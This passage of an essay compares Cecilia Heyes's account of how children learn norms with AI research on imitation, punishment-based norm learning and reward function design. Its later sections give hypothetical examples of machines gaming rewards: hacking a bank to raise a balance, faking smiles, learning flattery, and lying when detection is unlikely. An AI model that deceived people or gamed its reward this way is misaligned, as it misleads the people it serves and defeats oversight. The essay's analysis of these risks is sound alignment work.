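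In a small, flat world with four spheres, *T* rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow the expert, then approached 1 as it learned to remember. *T* then fell towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the order of the spheres by trial and error. It outscored the expert, which always went through the middle of each sphere when touching the edge was enough. An agent trained without an expert didn't learn to experiment this way, so in this world learning from others came first and made independent learning possible. When the tasks kept getting harder, the agent continued to rely on the expert.

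*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the work, reports ablations in worlds with five spheres. Agents scored zero if they lacked a memory, an expert or attention training. The agent without an expert learned to avoid the spheres, since it lost a point for a wrong guess. The agent without attention training ignored the expert beside it. Without dropout, an agent learned to follow the expert but couldn't repeat the route alone. In complicated landscapes, agents hardly learned anything if the tasks were neither varied nor adjusted to their ability.

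The team also tested the agent with recordings of a human player. In an empty world with four spheres, *T* reached 0.85, although the agent had trained only with the hand-written expert. In another test, the expert demonstrated one of two equally good directions. Over 1,000 trials, every complete circuit the agent made went in the direction it had seen. An agent that had worked out the order on its own would have gone the other way about half the time, so it must have learned the order from the expert.

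### How this kit compares with Heyes's

Only memory and attention training belong to the agent itself. The expert, the dropout and the varied tasks are part of its upbringing, which Heyes leaves out of her kit because culture supplies it. The DeepMind kit therefore resembles a child with a very good teacher, who is nearly always right, leaves the child alone often enough to practise, and never sets work that is much too hard. Few children have such a teacher, so the agent's success doesn't show that the same learner would do well in an ordinary home.

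The agent's memory corresponds to the greater capacity to remember in Heyes's list. Its attention training plays the role that Heyes gives to newborns' preferences for faces and voices, but is far more exact. A newborn's bias draws the eyes towards anything roughly like a face. The agent's training compares its estimate of the other player's position with the true position at every step when that player is present. This produces an error signal rather than a reward, so it is more like the built-in training signals that Marblestone describes than like a baby's pleasure in faces. The agent doesn't need the true positions after training.

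The DeepMind kit has no counterpart to social motivation, which Heyes thinks keeps children close to the people they learn from. The agent stays near the expert because doing so helps it earn points. So a learner can learn from others without liking company, as long as the others know how to get something the learner already finds rewarding. Norms are harder because they often require people to give something up for someone else's benefit. An agent that earns points only for its own spheres would have no reason to let another player go first.

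Yet this agent sometimes acted against its own interest. After the expert showed it a wrong route and vanished, it kept following that route, although it lost points for wrong spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues explain that it had trained only with nearly perfect experts, so it never had to learn when not to copy. They suggest training it with unreliable experts, and with experts who have different goals, so that it would learn whom to copy. Heyes expects people acting on general processes alone to make the same sort of mistake. A designer might welcome an agent that picked up customs so readily, but it would pick up bad ones just as readily.

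Nobody in this world approves or disapproves of what the agent does, so on Heyes's definition it isn't following a norm. It is more like a child who learns from her aunt which berries to pick. All the human demonstrations came from one member of the team. The team could have moved the spheres when the expert left, to test whether the agent had memorised their order or only a path across the ground, but they didn't. Nor do they offer their method as a direct model of how children develop. The work does show that a learner can acquire the ability to copy from reward alone, with some help directing its attention, in a world where copying is rewarded. This gives some support to Heyes's claim that imitation needn't be innate.

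### Learning what gets punished

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built simulated worlds in which agents can punish one another. In one, agents share a field of red, green and blue berries and can replant any patch in another colour. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the rest get twice as much from green. All of them do better by eating than by planting.

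If each patch's growth is proportional to its colour's share of the field, the crop of each colour is proportional to the square of its share, because a larger share means both more patches and faster growth. Three colours that each cover a third of the field give a total crop of 3 × (⅓)² = ⅓, while one colour covering the whole field gives 1. An agent that values red twice as much as the other colours would get about 0.44 from the mixed field, 2 from an all-red field and 1 from an all-blue one. Even a colour that no agent prefers is much better than a mixture, provided that everyone plants it.

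An agent can freeze a neighbour for a while by zapping it with a beam. A second zap soon afterwards costs the neighbour ten points. Agents can also see what their neighbours have been doing, because each agent takes the colour of the berry it last planted and tends to turn grey after eating. A grey agent is therefore probably eating without doing its share of the planting. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to meeting a child with chocolate on her face, whom you can scold without having seen her take the biscuit.

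Each agent has its own neural network and never learns what rewards the others get. But all of them have access to a record of every occasion when one agent could have zapped another, what it saw at the time, and whether it did so. Zapping counts as disapproval and holding back counts as approval. From this record each agent trains a classifier, a network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability, *q*, that the group would disapprove. The training reduces this error:

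error = −*z* log *q* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *q*)

Here *z* is 1 if there was a zap and 0 if there wasn't. If the classifier predicts a zap with probability 0.9 and a zap follows, the error is about 0.11. If no zap follows, the error is about 2.30, so training strongly corrects confident mistakes.

The programmers also gave the agents a drive. An agent gets a small reward for zapping someone when its classifier estimates at least a 50% probability of disapproval, and a penalty when the estimate is lower. In most runs the penalty was twice the reward. The penalty doesn't have to be enormous to matter. In one variation, the reward and penalty were both 0.9, less than the reward for eating an apple in another of the worlds. If the apple is worth 1, an agent that was penalized for zapping a rival but got to eat his apple would still come out 0.1 ahead.

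Groups of these agents settled on a single berry colour more often than groups with the same learning algorithm but without the drive. They also earned more in total, even after subtracting what they lost by being punished. In the berry field they zapped about as much as the other groups, so the improvement came from whom they zapped. Agents were punished more often for switching away from the usual colour or giving up planting, so they had more to lose by doing either. The drive also helped in a world where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

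The norms were arbitrary. Some groups ended up planting blue because a few agents happened to do so early on and zapped others who didn't, and the classifiers turned this accident into a standard. Chudek and Henrich's theory and Heyes's account of early enforcement both predict this, since both allow groups to get stuck with customs that nobody would have chosen.

### Which theory these agents resemble

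Vinitsky's agents combine parts of both theories. As in Sripada and Stich's model, they have parts dedicated to norms, a classifier that works out what the group disapproves of and a built-in motive to punish it. But the classifier starts with no rules and learns them much as any neural network learns to sort pictures. The agents also have no built-in motive to comply. They learn to plant the usual colour because they get zapped for planting another, and Heyes thinks small children begin to comply in the same way.

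| | Heyes's child | Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent | Vinitsky and colleagues' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from reward | yes | yes | yes |
| Memory | yes | yes | yes |
| Attention to others | drawn to faces and voices from birth | trained to track the other player | no special training |
| Liking for company or approval | yes | no | no |
| Way of recognising disapproval | learned | none needed | labelled by the programmers |
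| Drive to punish what the group punishes | no | no | yes |

The programmers also told every agent which events count as disapproval. A child has to learn that a raised eyebrow is a rebuke, that a raised voice may be only excitement, and that her uncle goes silent when he disapproves most. Byrnes's work on the grounding problem is about how a brain could learn this, a problem the simulation leaves out.

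The agents without the drive did worse, but they also lacked most of what Heyes puts in her kit, so their results don't show that general learning can't produce norms. They didn't enjoy approval, and they had no preference for the familiar, which she thinks explains much early enforcement. A fairer test would give them these features instead of the classifier and the drive to punish.

In the berry field, Heyes's agents might struggle at first. Early in learning, few agents plant consistently and most are eating, so grey is probably the usual colour. Agents that disliked the unfamiliar would be colder towards the few who planted, and the group might end up enforcing a norm against planting. A liking for others' approval could help if agents approved of neighbours who made berries grow, but they would need some way to connect a neighbour's planting with the later crop. Someone could build this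 simulation, and it would test her explanation of enforcement more directly than the existing ones do.

The same research points to a difficulty for any agent that learns norms from punishment. The programmers had to stop the classifiers from learning partway through training. When the classifiers kept learning, the group's earnings rose sharply and then soon fell. Vinitsky and colleagues weren't sure why. One possibility is that once nobody broke the norm, the classifiers saw no new examples of what the group punished and forgot what it was, so the old behaviour came back. Another is that the agents were still zapping hard workers by mistake, and the classifiers learned to recommend zapping them.

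Public knowledge of punishments also helped. Agents that learned only from the zaps they saw themselves did better than agents without the drive, but not as well as agents with the full record. Gossip gives people similar information, since a child who has never seen anyone steal may have heard what happened to someone who did.

These agents had little chance to misbehave in secret, because their colours revealed their violations. We therefore can't tell from the simulation whether they would follow a norm when unobserved, which is the hard case for Heyes. They complied to avoid zaps, so they would probably stop complying if the zaps ended.

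### Why a pointless rule might help

Rules that seem useless may help keep a group from forgetting how to punish, because they give people more rules to break. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), agents look for berries, some of which are poisonous. The poison takes effect late, so agents have trouble learning which berry made them ill. If the group punishes anyone who eats the poisonous kind, the bad consequence comes at once and agents learn to avoid those berries more easily.

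The researchers then added a rule against eating a harmless berry, which removed a good food without protecting anyone. But agents with both rules learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably than agents with only the useful rule, and they did better in the middle stages of learning.

The likely reason is that the rule against the harmless berry gives agents more practice at punishing. Suppose that an agent's skill at punishing starts at 0 and moves a fifth of the way towards 1 each time it gets a chance to punish someone. If it sees four people eat the poisonous berry, its skill reaches about 0.59. If it also sees four people eat the forbidden harmless berry, its skill reaches about 0.83. It then protects the others from the poison better, which may be worth more than the food lost by forbidding the harmless berry. Once everyone has learned to enforce the useful rule, the extra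 practice is worth much less, but the group still loses the food.

The practice effect may help explain why rules about clothes and food, which are common in human societies, last without doing any direct good. Chudek and Henrich's explanation is that punishment can sustain any custom. The two explanations are compatible, and the practice effect adds a benefit to rules that are only a burden in Chudek and Henrich's account.

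But practice with the harmless berry helps with the poisonous one only if the agent treats both offences as the same kind of thing. As Vinitsky and colleagues point out, the researchers built the classification of good and bad behaviour into this simulation. A child would have to come to see eating the wrong food and wearing the wrong hat as both naughty. She could learn this in the ordinary way, since adults' scolding faces look much the same in both cases. Or she might inherit a readiness to see both as violations, as Sripada and Stich suppose. The simulation is equally compatible with both possibilities.

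### Learning norms from text

The agents that learned from an expert or from punishments are several years old and started with untrained networks. Many other programs look for norms directly. *Norm mining, identification, and detection*, a systematic review, describes several methods. Some programs count how often other agents do something and add it to a list of possible norms when the count passes a threshold. Others keep a log of what agents do, sometimes including punishments, or observe only a few trusted agents.

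A robot that learns norms by counting how often people do something can mistake common behaviour for required behaviour. In a library, it would conclude that people must whisper, but also that they must wear glasses if enough readers did. Heyes would point out that children make similar mistakes when they say that someone isn't allowed to listen to unusual music. A robot that logged punishments instead would avoid the mistake about glasses but miss any norm that everyone obeys, because nobody is punished for breaking it.

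Today's most capable AI systems instead get much of their knowledge of norms by training on enormous amounts of text. A language model has never been hugged or frowned at, but people often write about who behaved badly and what they should have done instead. A language model therefore first learns to say what people ought to do, which Heyes thinks children learn last. If it learns to behave well afterwards, it follows her sequence in reverse.

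Whether predicting a norm counts as following it depends partly on what following means. Heyes defines normativity by behaviour, so a machine without feelings or drives could still qualify. But she defines compliance as behaviour that other people's reactions sustain, and nobody has reacted to the behaviour of a model trained only to predict text. It writes "thank you" because those words usually come next. Developers usually train the model further with rewards based on people's ratings of its replies, and then some of its politeness persists because people approved of it. By Heyes's definition this would be compliance of the simplest kind, like a two-year-old's when she hands over a block.

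Her definition may be too generous for a designer, who also needs to know what the machine will do when behaving well means giving something up. Some researchers have linked knowledge of norms from text to an agent's motives, which helps show what else is needed. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* describes work by Nahian and colleagues, who trained a model on examples of good and bad behaviour, such as those in children's stories. The model, which researchers call a "normative prior", then biases an agent's reinforcement learning towards behaviour that fits the norms.

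Suppose that an agent gains *g* by doing something, that the normative prior gives a probability *p* that it is wrong, and that the programmer sets a weight λ on being wrong. One simple rule would give the action a value of:

*g* − λ*p*

The agent will break the norm whenever the gain *g* is larger than λ*p*. With λ = 1 and *p* = 0.95, the threshold is 0.95. If the model learns to recognise wrongdoing almost perfectly, so that *p* is 0.99, the threshold only rises to 0.99. Doubling λ instead raises it to about 1.9. Better knowledge of norms therefore helps an agent that is unsure what is wrong, but does very little to restrain one that already knows and gains enough from doing it anyway.

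Norms learned from text can also be out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives the example of children's stories that are 10 or 20 years old and reflect ideas about parenting that have since gone out of fashion. Adding more stories from the same period would only strengthen the old norm in the model. A child can unlearn an outdated norm because the people around her react to what she does now, but a model trained once on a fixed collection of stories gets no such reactions. Under the formula used for sharing, ten occasions without approval reduce an old expectation to about a tenth of what it was.

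Testing whether a language model can say what is socially appropriate measures only commentary, one of Heyes's three kinds of normative behaviour. To test compliance, researchers would have to let the model gain something by breaking a norm it had just described correctly, and vary how likely it seemed that anyone would find out. To test enforcement, they would have to see what it did when another agent broke the norm, without asking its opinion. Vinitsky's agents have no language, so they would score zero on commentary, but they would do fairly well on enforcement.

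## Whether the kit can be written as a design for innate drives

The simulated agents could learn to punish one another because their programmers had decided which events counted as disapproval and what an agent gained by joining in. Anyone building Heyes's kit into a machine would have to make similar decisions about smiles, faces and company, because her account leaves them open.

A small mistake in these decisions can matter a great deal. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes points out that the reward function takes up very little of a program's code but largely determines what the program ends up doing. AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games, gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If someone swapped the two numbers, it would become very good at losing. Byrnes adds that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs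 on what to reward and the rest on how to get as much reward as possible.

### What a usable drive needs

Hunger is a good model of a fully specified drive. Byrnes describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that respond when an animal is undernourished. Besides making it hungry and rewarding it for getting food, they slow its growth and reduce its fertility and its sensitivity to pain. To write an artificial drive like this, a programmer would have to settle five things:

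- the trigger, which for hunger is a shortage of nutrients
- the output, such as a reward, an unpleasant feeling or a shift of attention
- the strength, compared with the agent's other drives
- the timing, meaning when in development the drive switches on and whether it ever switches off
- a safeguard that stops the agent from getting the reward without doing what the drive is for

In *Conclusion*, the last post of his introductory series, Byrnes says his research aims to find the exact input-output functions behind human social instincts. Finding them would establish what triggers those instincts and what outputs they produce.

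Comparisons between species leave the strength of a social drive almost entirely open. Suppose a biscuit is worth 1 to both a chimpanzee and a child, and a smile is worth 0.1 to the chimpanzee. The smile could be worth 0.11 or 10 to the child, and either would count as the "greater sensitivity to social rewards" that Heyes describes. At 0.11, she would need ten smiles to make up for giving away one biscuit. At 10, she would give up nine biscuits for a single smile, and a machine with the same setting might neglect everything else its designers wanted from it.

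Some innate drives may be useful only early in training. Byrnes thinks an AGI will need built-in curiosity at first, when it knows nothing. Later it will have learned that information helps it get other things, so it will look for information anyway, and the designer could probably turn the curiosity off. He thinks the same may be true of a drive to attend to people.

Hunger is hard to cheat, since chewing gum does nothing about the shortage of nutrients. Other drives are easier to cheat. Byrnes imagines an agent that gets a reward whenever a company's bank balance goes up. A weak agent might do useful work, but a more capable one could find that borrowing money or hacking into the bank's website also raises the balance. The drive would therefore seem to work in early tests and fail later, when failure would do more damage. Like the weak agent, a baby who likes smiles is safe because she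 has no way to manufacture them.

### An audit of the kit

The table applies these five requirements to each part of the kit. "Open" means that a designer would have to decide.

| Part of the kit | Trigger | Output | Strength | Timing | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking smiles and attention | a smile or someone's attention; how to recognise them is open | reward | greater than in other primates; no figure | probably from birth; end open | open |
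| Liking to get a response | an event that one's own action predicts or controls | reward | greater than in other animals; no figure | from birth; end open | open; a light switch would do |
| Tolerance | being close to other people | less aggression | less aggressive than earlier primates; no figure | open | hardly needed |
| Preference for faces | dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth | longer looking | enough to favour the upright pattern over the inverted one | from birth; seems to weaken in the second month | experience narrows it |
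| Preference for speech | speech, as against similar artificial sounds | attention and effort to hear more | enough to make newborns suck harder | from birth | experience narrows it |
| Associative learning | any events that go together | links between them | faster than in other apes; no figure | all through life | not applicable |
| Memory and self-control | no particular event | none; they help with every task | greater than in other apes; no figure | grow through childhood | not applicable |

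Only two parts of the kit, liking smiles and liking to get a response, are drives that reward the child. Tolerance is more like a weakened drive, since it makes people less ready to attack. A designer could get the same result by leaving out anger, but a machine that never gets angry isn't necessarily friendly.

The two preferences, for faces and for speech, direct attention without making anything good or bad. They are also the easiest parts to build. Byrnes says a drive to attend to language needs only a reasonably accurate classifier for human speech, which he calls trivial with today's tools. Attention still influences values indirectly, because it influences whom the learner learns from. Heyes argues that animals and children up to about five copy high-status individuals partly because those individuals are bigger, louder or easier to find by following other people's gaze. A machine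 with the same bias might learn its norms from whoever was loudest.

Learning speed and memory are capacities that a designer could enlarge far beyond the human range. In *Two paths forward* (2022, since revised), Byrnes imagines an AGI with ten times as many virtual neurons as would fit in a human brain. He doesn't know whether this would change its motives. He sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness in people, and his examples are two very clever scientists, the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was a good person as far as he can tell, and the physicist William Shockley, whom he can't stand.

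Byrnes argues that capacity can't supply values. Suppose someone says you ought to put pebbles in your ears because they have no pebbles in them and really should. You can keep asking why until he mentions something you already find pleasant or unpleasant. A machine with a better memory could recite more reasons for being kind, but none would motivate it unless some drive made it care about them. Heyes's theory has the same consequence, because conditioned reinforcement has to start from something already rewarding.

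The parts of the kit that could make a machine interested in people are the least specified, and even a complete specification might not make it care about their welfare. Heyes cites evidence that toddlers help because they want to engage with people, not because they want to make them better off. The difference rarely matters in a toddler, but a machine that helped only for the sake of the interaction might prefer problems that take a long time to solve.

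### Three dark blobs

The preference for faces shows how far even the best-specified part is from a finished design. A programmer could write a detector for it in a few lines. Divide a patch of the picture into nine squares, three by three, and measure how bright each one is, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Let *E* be the average brightness of the top-left, top-right and bottom-middle squares, where the eyes and mouth would be, and let *S* be the average of the other six. The score is:

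*F* = *S* − *E*

A drawing of three black dots on white paper scores 1, and it scores −0.5 upside down, so the detector's score depends on orientation. If a man's eyes and mouth have a brightness of 0.4 and the rest of his face 0.7, his face scores 0.3. Like the drawing, an American wall socket might score higher than the man's face, because it has two slots above a round hole.

Being drawn to face-like drawings doesn't do babies much harm, because a drawing never smiles or answers when a baby coos, so she has little reason to keep looking at it. Heyes thinks that learning narrows the bias, and by four months babies prefer human faces that are looking straight at them, which are also the ones most likely to smile at them. The blob detector therefore only has to turn her roughly toward faces, and she learns to prefer real ones because she likes smiles and responses. But those drives have no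 safeguards of their own, so a designer who relies on them still faces the same problem.

Another way to get a more specific detector is to use a crude one to train it, as in Byrnes's account of how goslings learn to recognise their mother. Suppose a machine spends its first week in a family home, and the blob detector goes off 95 times for people and five times for wall sockets. A second detector trained on these 100 examples would learn in detail what people look like. It would also learn to classify sockets as people, because the first detector labelled them that way every time. More examples from the first detector wouldn't correct the mistake. The machine needs some other signal that distinguishes people from sockets.

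The obvious test is whether the face responds. A programmer could replace the blobs with a modern face recogniser, so that the machine no longer mistakes sockets for faces, and then require the face to react to what the machine does. Suppose a person visibly reacts to 80% of the machine's remarks, and a face in a looping video seems to react to 30% of them by coincidence. If the machine accepts only faces that react to at least four out of five remarks, it will accept a person about 74% of the time and the video about 3% of the time.

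That test would exclude photographs and recordings, but an animated character that responds would pass, and a capable machine could make one. The designer could also require the machine's own learned understanding to agree that a person is present. Byrnes similarly combines a crude detector with learned expectations to explain why toddlers are afraid of strangers. The detector signals that an adult is close by, and the child is frightened unless she has learned to expect comfort from that adult. If the stranger stays and plays nicely, she learns to expect comfort from him and isn't afraid on his next visit.

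In a machine, however, the reward also trains the learned part. If the machine gets a reward whenever it judges that a smiling person is present, training will push it towards making that judgement. The designer could prevent this by freezing the detector after a certain age, as Byrnes supposes a gosling's brain does. But then nobody could correct the detector's mistakes without unfreezing it, and the machine could discover those mistakes at any point afterwards.

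### The same code in two households

Suppose that these problems are solved and a machine recognises real smiles on real people. A simple reward function for Heyes's early processes might be:

*r* = *w*₁*s* + *w*₂*f* − *w*₃*u*

Here *s* is 1 for a smile, −1 for a frown and 0 for neither. Familiarity, *f*, is the share of similar occasions on which the people around the machine have done the same thing. Surprise, *u*, is how unexpected the act is, simplified here to 1 − *f*. Heyes treats the comfort of familiar things and the discomfort of unexpected ones as separate effects, so each has its own weight. The weights, 1 for smiles, 0.2 for familiarity and 0.3 for surprise, are invented.

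A programmer puts identical machines in two households whose members like to sing and ask the machine what it thought of their singing. The machine can say truthfully that they were out of tune, or it can say they were wonderful. In the honest household, people tell the truth on 90% of such occasions. Four times in five they smile at a truthful answer and frown at flattery, and the rest of the time they do the opposite. In the flattering household, people flatter on 90% of such occasions, and four times in five they smile at flattery and frown at a truthful answer.

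An honest answer in the honest household earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from smiles and frowns, plus 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for familiarity, minus 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for surprise, for a total of 0.75. The other values are calculated the same way. When the machine only watches a guest, nobody smiles or frowns at it, so *s* is 0.

| | Honest household | Flattering household |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an honest answer | 0.75 | −0.85 |
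| Giving a flattering answer | −0.85 | 0.75 |
| Watching a guest be honest | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Watching a guest flatter | −0.25 | 0.15 |

One machine learns to be honest and the other learns to flatter. Each also finds it unpleasant to watch a guest do the opposite, and if discomfort makes it colder to people, it will enforce the local custom too. Changing the formula's weights could change how strongly the machines hold these habits, but it couldn't make both machines honest. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, and the households are mirror images, so the second machine will value flattery as much as the first values honesty.

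Heyes draws the same conclusion about people who rely on the early processes alone, because these processes didn't evolve specifically to promote cooperation. This is why she thinks parents, teachers, politicians and lawyers have more responsibility for norms than the nativist view implies.

Even a machine raised in an honest household may not become honest. Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying, which sounds sensible, is in practice the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds terrible, because the reward function can respond only to lies that somebody detects.

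Suppose the machine has broken a cup. If it confesses, it gets the usual average of 0.6 for honesty (leaving out familiarity and surprise). If it blames the cat and the family believes it, it gets a smile, worth 1. If the family catches it lying, it gets a frown, worth −1. When the chance of being caught is *d*, a lie is worth (1 − *d*) − *d* = 1 − 2*d* on average, which is more than confessing whenever *d* is below 0.2. A small child who gets caught half the time averages 0 from lying, and so learns to own up. A machine that gets caught one time in twenty averages 0.9 per lie, so the same loving and truthful family would reinforce its lying.

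### How a machine's situation differs from a child's

Programmers can choose the environment where a machine first learns, but not the world it works in afterwards. If it keeps learning there, its behaviour may change. Byrnes compares the programmers to parents who shape their children's behaviour at home, then find that years in a distant city have changed it.

The two households show how fast this could happen. Suppose the machine from the honest household has tried each kind of answer ten times. By the learning formula used for sharing, with α at 0.2, it values honesty at about 0.67 and flattery at about −0.76. It then serves customers who behave like the flattering household. Each honest answer now earns −0.85, and after 13 of them the machine values honesty less than flattery. It tries flattery, finds it rewarding and doesn't go back.

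A child who gave her opinion of someone's singing once a week would take three months to reach that point, and a parent might notice and talk to her before then. A machine that answered a thousand customers a day would get there in under twenty minutes. Real children would also change more slowly than the formula suggests, because they have habits and, later, guilt. But Heyes accepts that the early processes do nothing to protect a norm from change, whereas Sripada and Stich's database would.

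A single child can't outvote the adults raising her, but a machine can be copied, and enough copies could outvote everyone else on what is normal. Suppose 100 honest people live with 900 copies of the flattering machine. A newcomer that learns what is normal by counting would find flattery on 90% of occasions, and would be as comfortable with it as if the people were flatterers too. If the copies also smiled at one another's flattery, they would supply most of the approval as well.

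Children also need their carers. If a child's liking for smiles is partly learned, meals and comfort keep renewing it, because the people who smile at her also feed her. In a machine that gets electricity whether or not anyone is pleased with it, a learned liking for smiles might fade. A built-in liking wouldn't fade, but the machine would depend on people only for smiles. It could then treat a person's goodwill as one of several ways to produce a smile, and choose a threat or a trick if that was quicker.

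Byrnes distinguishes two arguments for trusting a machine with human-like drives. The first is that if the machine were within the human range in every respect, we could expect it to behave as people do. It won't be, so designers need the second, harder argument, which would explain exactly how drives and experience combine to form moral feelings, and then predict what a particular machine will become. He says we don't yet have a full account of this. Heyes's theory would be a useful part of one, but it mainly explains how children come to share the norms around them, and covers much less of what would happen with learners that were faster, more numerous and less dependent than children.

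### Choosing the upbringing

A small kit takes on the values of its surroundings, but Byrnes argues that the popular suggestion of raising an AGI in a loving human family wouldn't work by itself. People have occasionally raised wolves and chimpanzees with affection and gentle discipline, and the stories often end in serious injury. He also quotes an older argument that a child's response to kind parents is a complicated piece of design, and that it would be easier to program a machine to be nice unconditionally than to be nice if its parents are.

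Heyes could answer that her kit is meant to supply this response. Children differ from wolves because they like smiles more, watch faces and learn faster, and a machine with these features would respond too, unlike a rock. But the two households show that the kit makes a learner become like the people nearby, whoever they are. A designer who relied on it would have to control who the machine spent time with for as long as it kept learning.

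Byrnes's first approximation is that designers should mostly ignore childhood, because a machine that keeps learning will settle into whatever suits its drives and the real world. He then qualifies this considerably. People from very different cultures do end up with different ideas of a good life, and nobody has time to try every alternative. An AGI might also act irreversibly soon after its childhood. And because code is easier to edit than a brain, it might make its early desires permanent. That would be an improvement for the machine that went to work for flatterers, if it kept its liking for honesty, but the machine from the flattering household could make its liking for flattery permanent in the same way.

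Heyes has some evidence about which kinds of upbringing help people. Between the ages of 10 and 15, children's moral reasoning develops further if their parents and friends talk with them about moral conflicts in their own lives, ask for their opinions and check that they have understood. Among people aged 5 to 86, scores on a standard test of moral reasoning also rise steadily with years of formal education. These are correlations, so some of the effect may come from other traits of families that talk this way and send their children to school for longer. Both findings are also about reasoning, which a machine could learn to do well without acting on it.

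According to Byrnes, a 2017 paper by Jilk and colleagues proposes a more careful version of the plan, in which designers would install human social instincts in an AGI before raising it in a loving family. Byrnes thinks such an upbringing would probably work, although he doubts it is necessary. The instincts he has in mind go well beyond Heyes's kit.

### Adding specific drives

Byrnes proposes that the right innate social instincts plus the right life experience will produce an AGI that cares about people. In *Reward Function Design*, he describes human social instincts as an apparent existence proof that some reward functions don't produce ruthless agents. Designers could then improve on these instincts by leaving out spite and making compassion stronger, perhaps stronger than it is in any person.

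If Heyes is right that much of what keeps people from being ruthless comes from culture, this existence proof is less useful than it looks, because copying the circuits would copy only part of the cause. Byrnes also expects the copy to be incomplete, and suggests we might realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social behaviour. The missing part could matter most in situations that people rarely face but an AGI might face every day.

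A designer could also add a drive for a value the small kit lacks, such as a dislike of lying. In the cup example, if the penalty for a detected lie is *P*, a lie is worth (1 − *d*) − *dP*, which is more than confessing is worth whenever *d* is less than 0.4/(1 + *P*). With a penalty of 1, a machine that gets caught less than 20% of the time does better by lying. To deter a machine that gets caught only 1% of the time, the penalty would have to be at least 39.

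Penalties of that size punish honest machines too, because no lie detector is perfect. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of honest answers, the average penalty for an honest answer is 0.02 × 39 = 0.78, which exceeds the 0.6 reward for honesty. The machine would learn to say as little as possible. Better detection would help much more than harsher punishment, and it might come from interpretability, which means reading a machine's thoughts from its internal workings. Byrnes hopes interpretability will provide additional evidence that a machine is safe, but he doubts that it and testing in a closed environment would be enough on their own.

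Even if the added drives are good, competition could remove them. Byrnes expects pressure to replace generous machines with selfish and ruthlessly competitive ones. The social rewards in Heyes's kit would be easy to remove, since a machine without them could be just as capable.

### Writing the rules down

Heyes thinks that because the early processes accept any custom, producing and maintaining good behaviour depends more on explicit reasoning about norms. She also thinks this reasoning is less secure than nativists suppose, because it relies on institutions that can change quickly with politics and the economy. It often fails to control what people do, since many moral judgements come from quick feelings that people justify afterwards.

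Unlike a parent, a programmer can write a rule directly into the learner and protect it from later learning. That would give a machine something like the database that Heyes thinks people lack. The rules could also cover whom to learn from. Heyes cites a study in which adults followed an adviser's suggestions to the extent that they believed he was trying to help them, and stopped when the experimenters told them he didn't know what he was recommending. She thinks people learn such rules from one another. A machine with a rule to discount praise from anyone who gains by its flattery would be harder to corrupt, and could work among flatterers for longer than 13 conversations.

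A stored rule still needs something to make the machine follow it. A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that language model developers already write down rules for how a model should behave, then have another language model interpret them and produce the reward signal. Unlike smiles, these rules can refer to truth directly. But the judging model can only penalise lies that it recognises, so the calculation about the broken cup applies to it as much as to the family.

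Rules also go wrong in situations their designers didn't imagine. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes that a machine should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose a designer rewards a machine for smiles and tests it in a nursery, where only happy children smile. The reward fits two aims equally well, happy children and smiling faces, so the machine gives each a probability of one half. Later it gets access to a printer. Printing photographs of smiles is worth 1 if the designer wanted smiling faces and 0 if she wanted happy children, which averages 0.5. Making a real child happy is worth 1 either way, so the machine does that instead of printing photographs.

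This is a much better safeguard than a more accurate smile detector, since it works even though the detector can't tell a photograph from a child. But it assumes the machine already wants to do what its designer meant. Byrnes's list of possible drives for an AGI includes a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, but he notes that nobody knows how to implement it.
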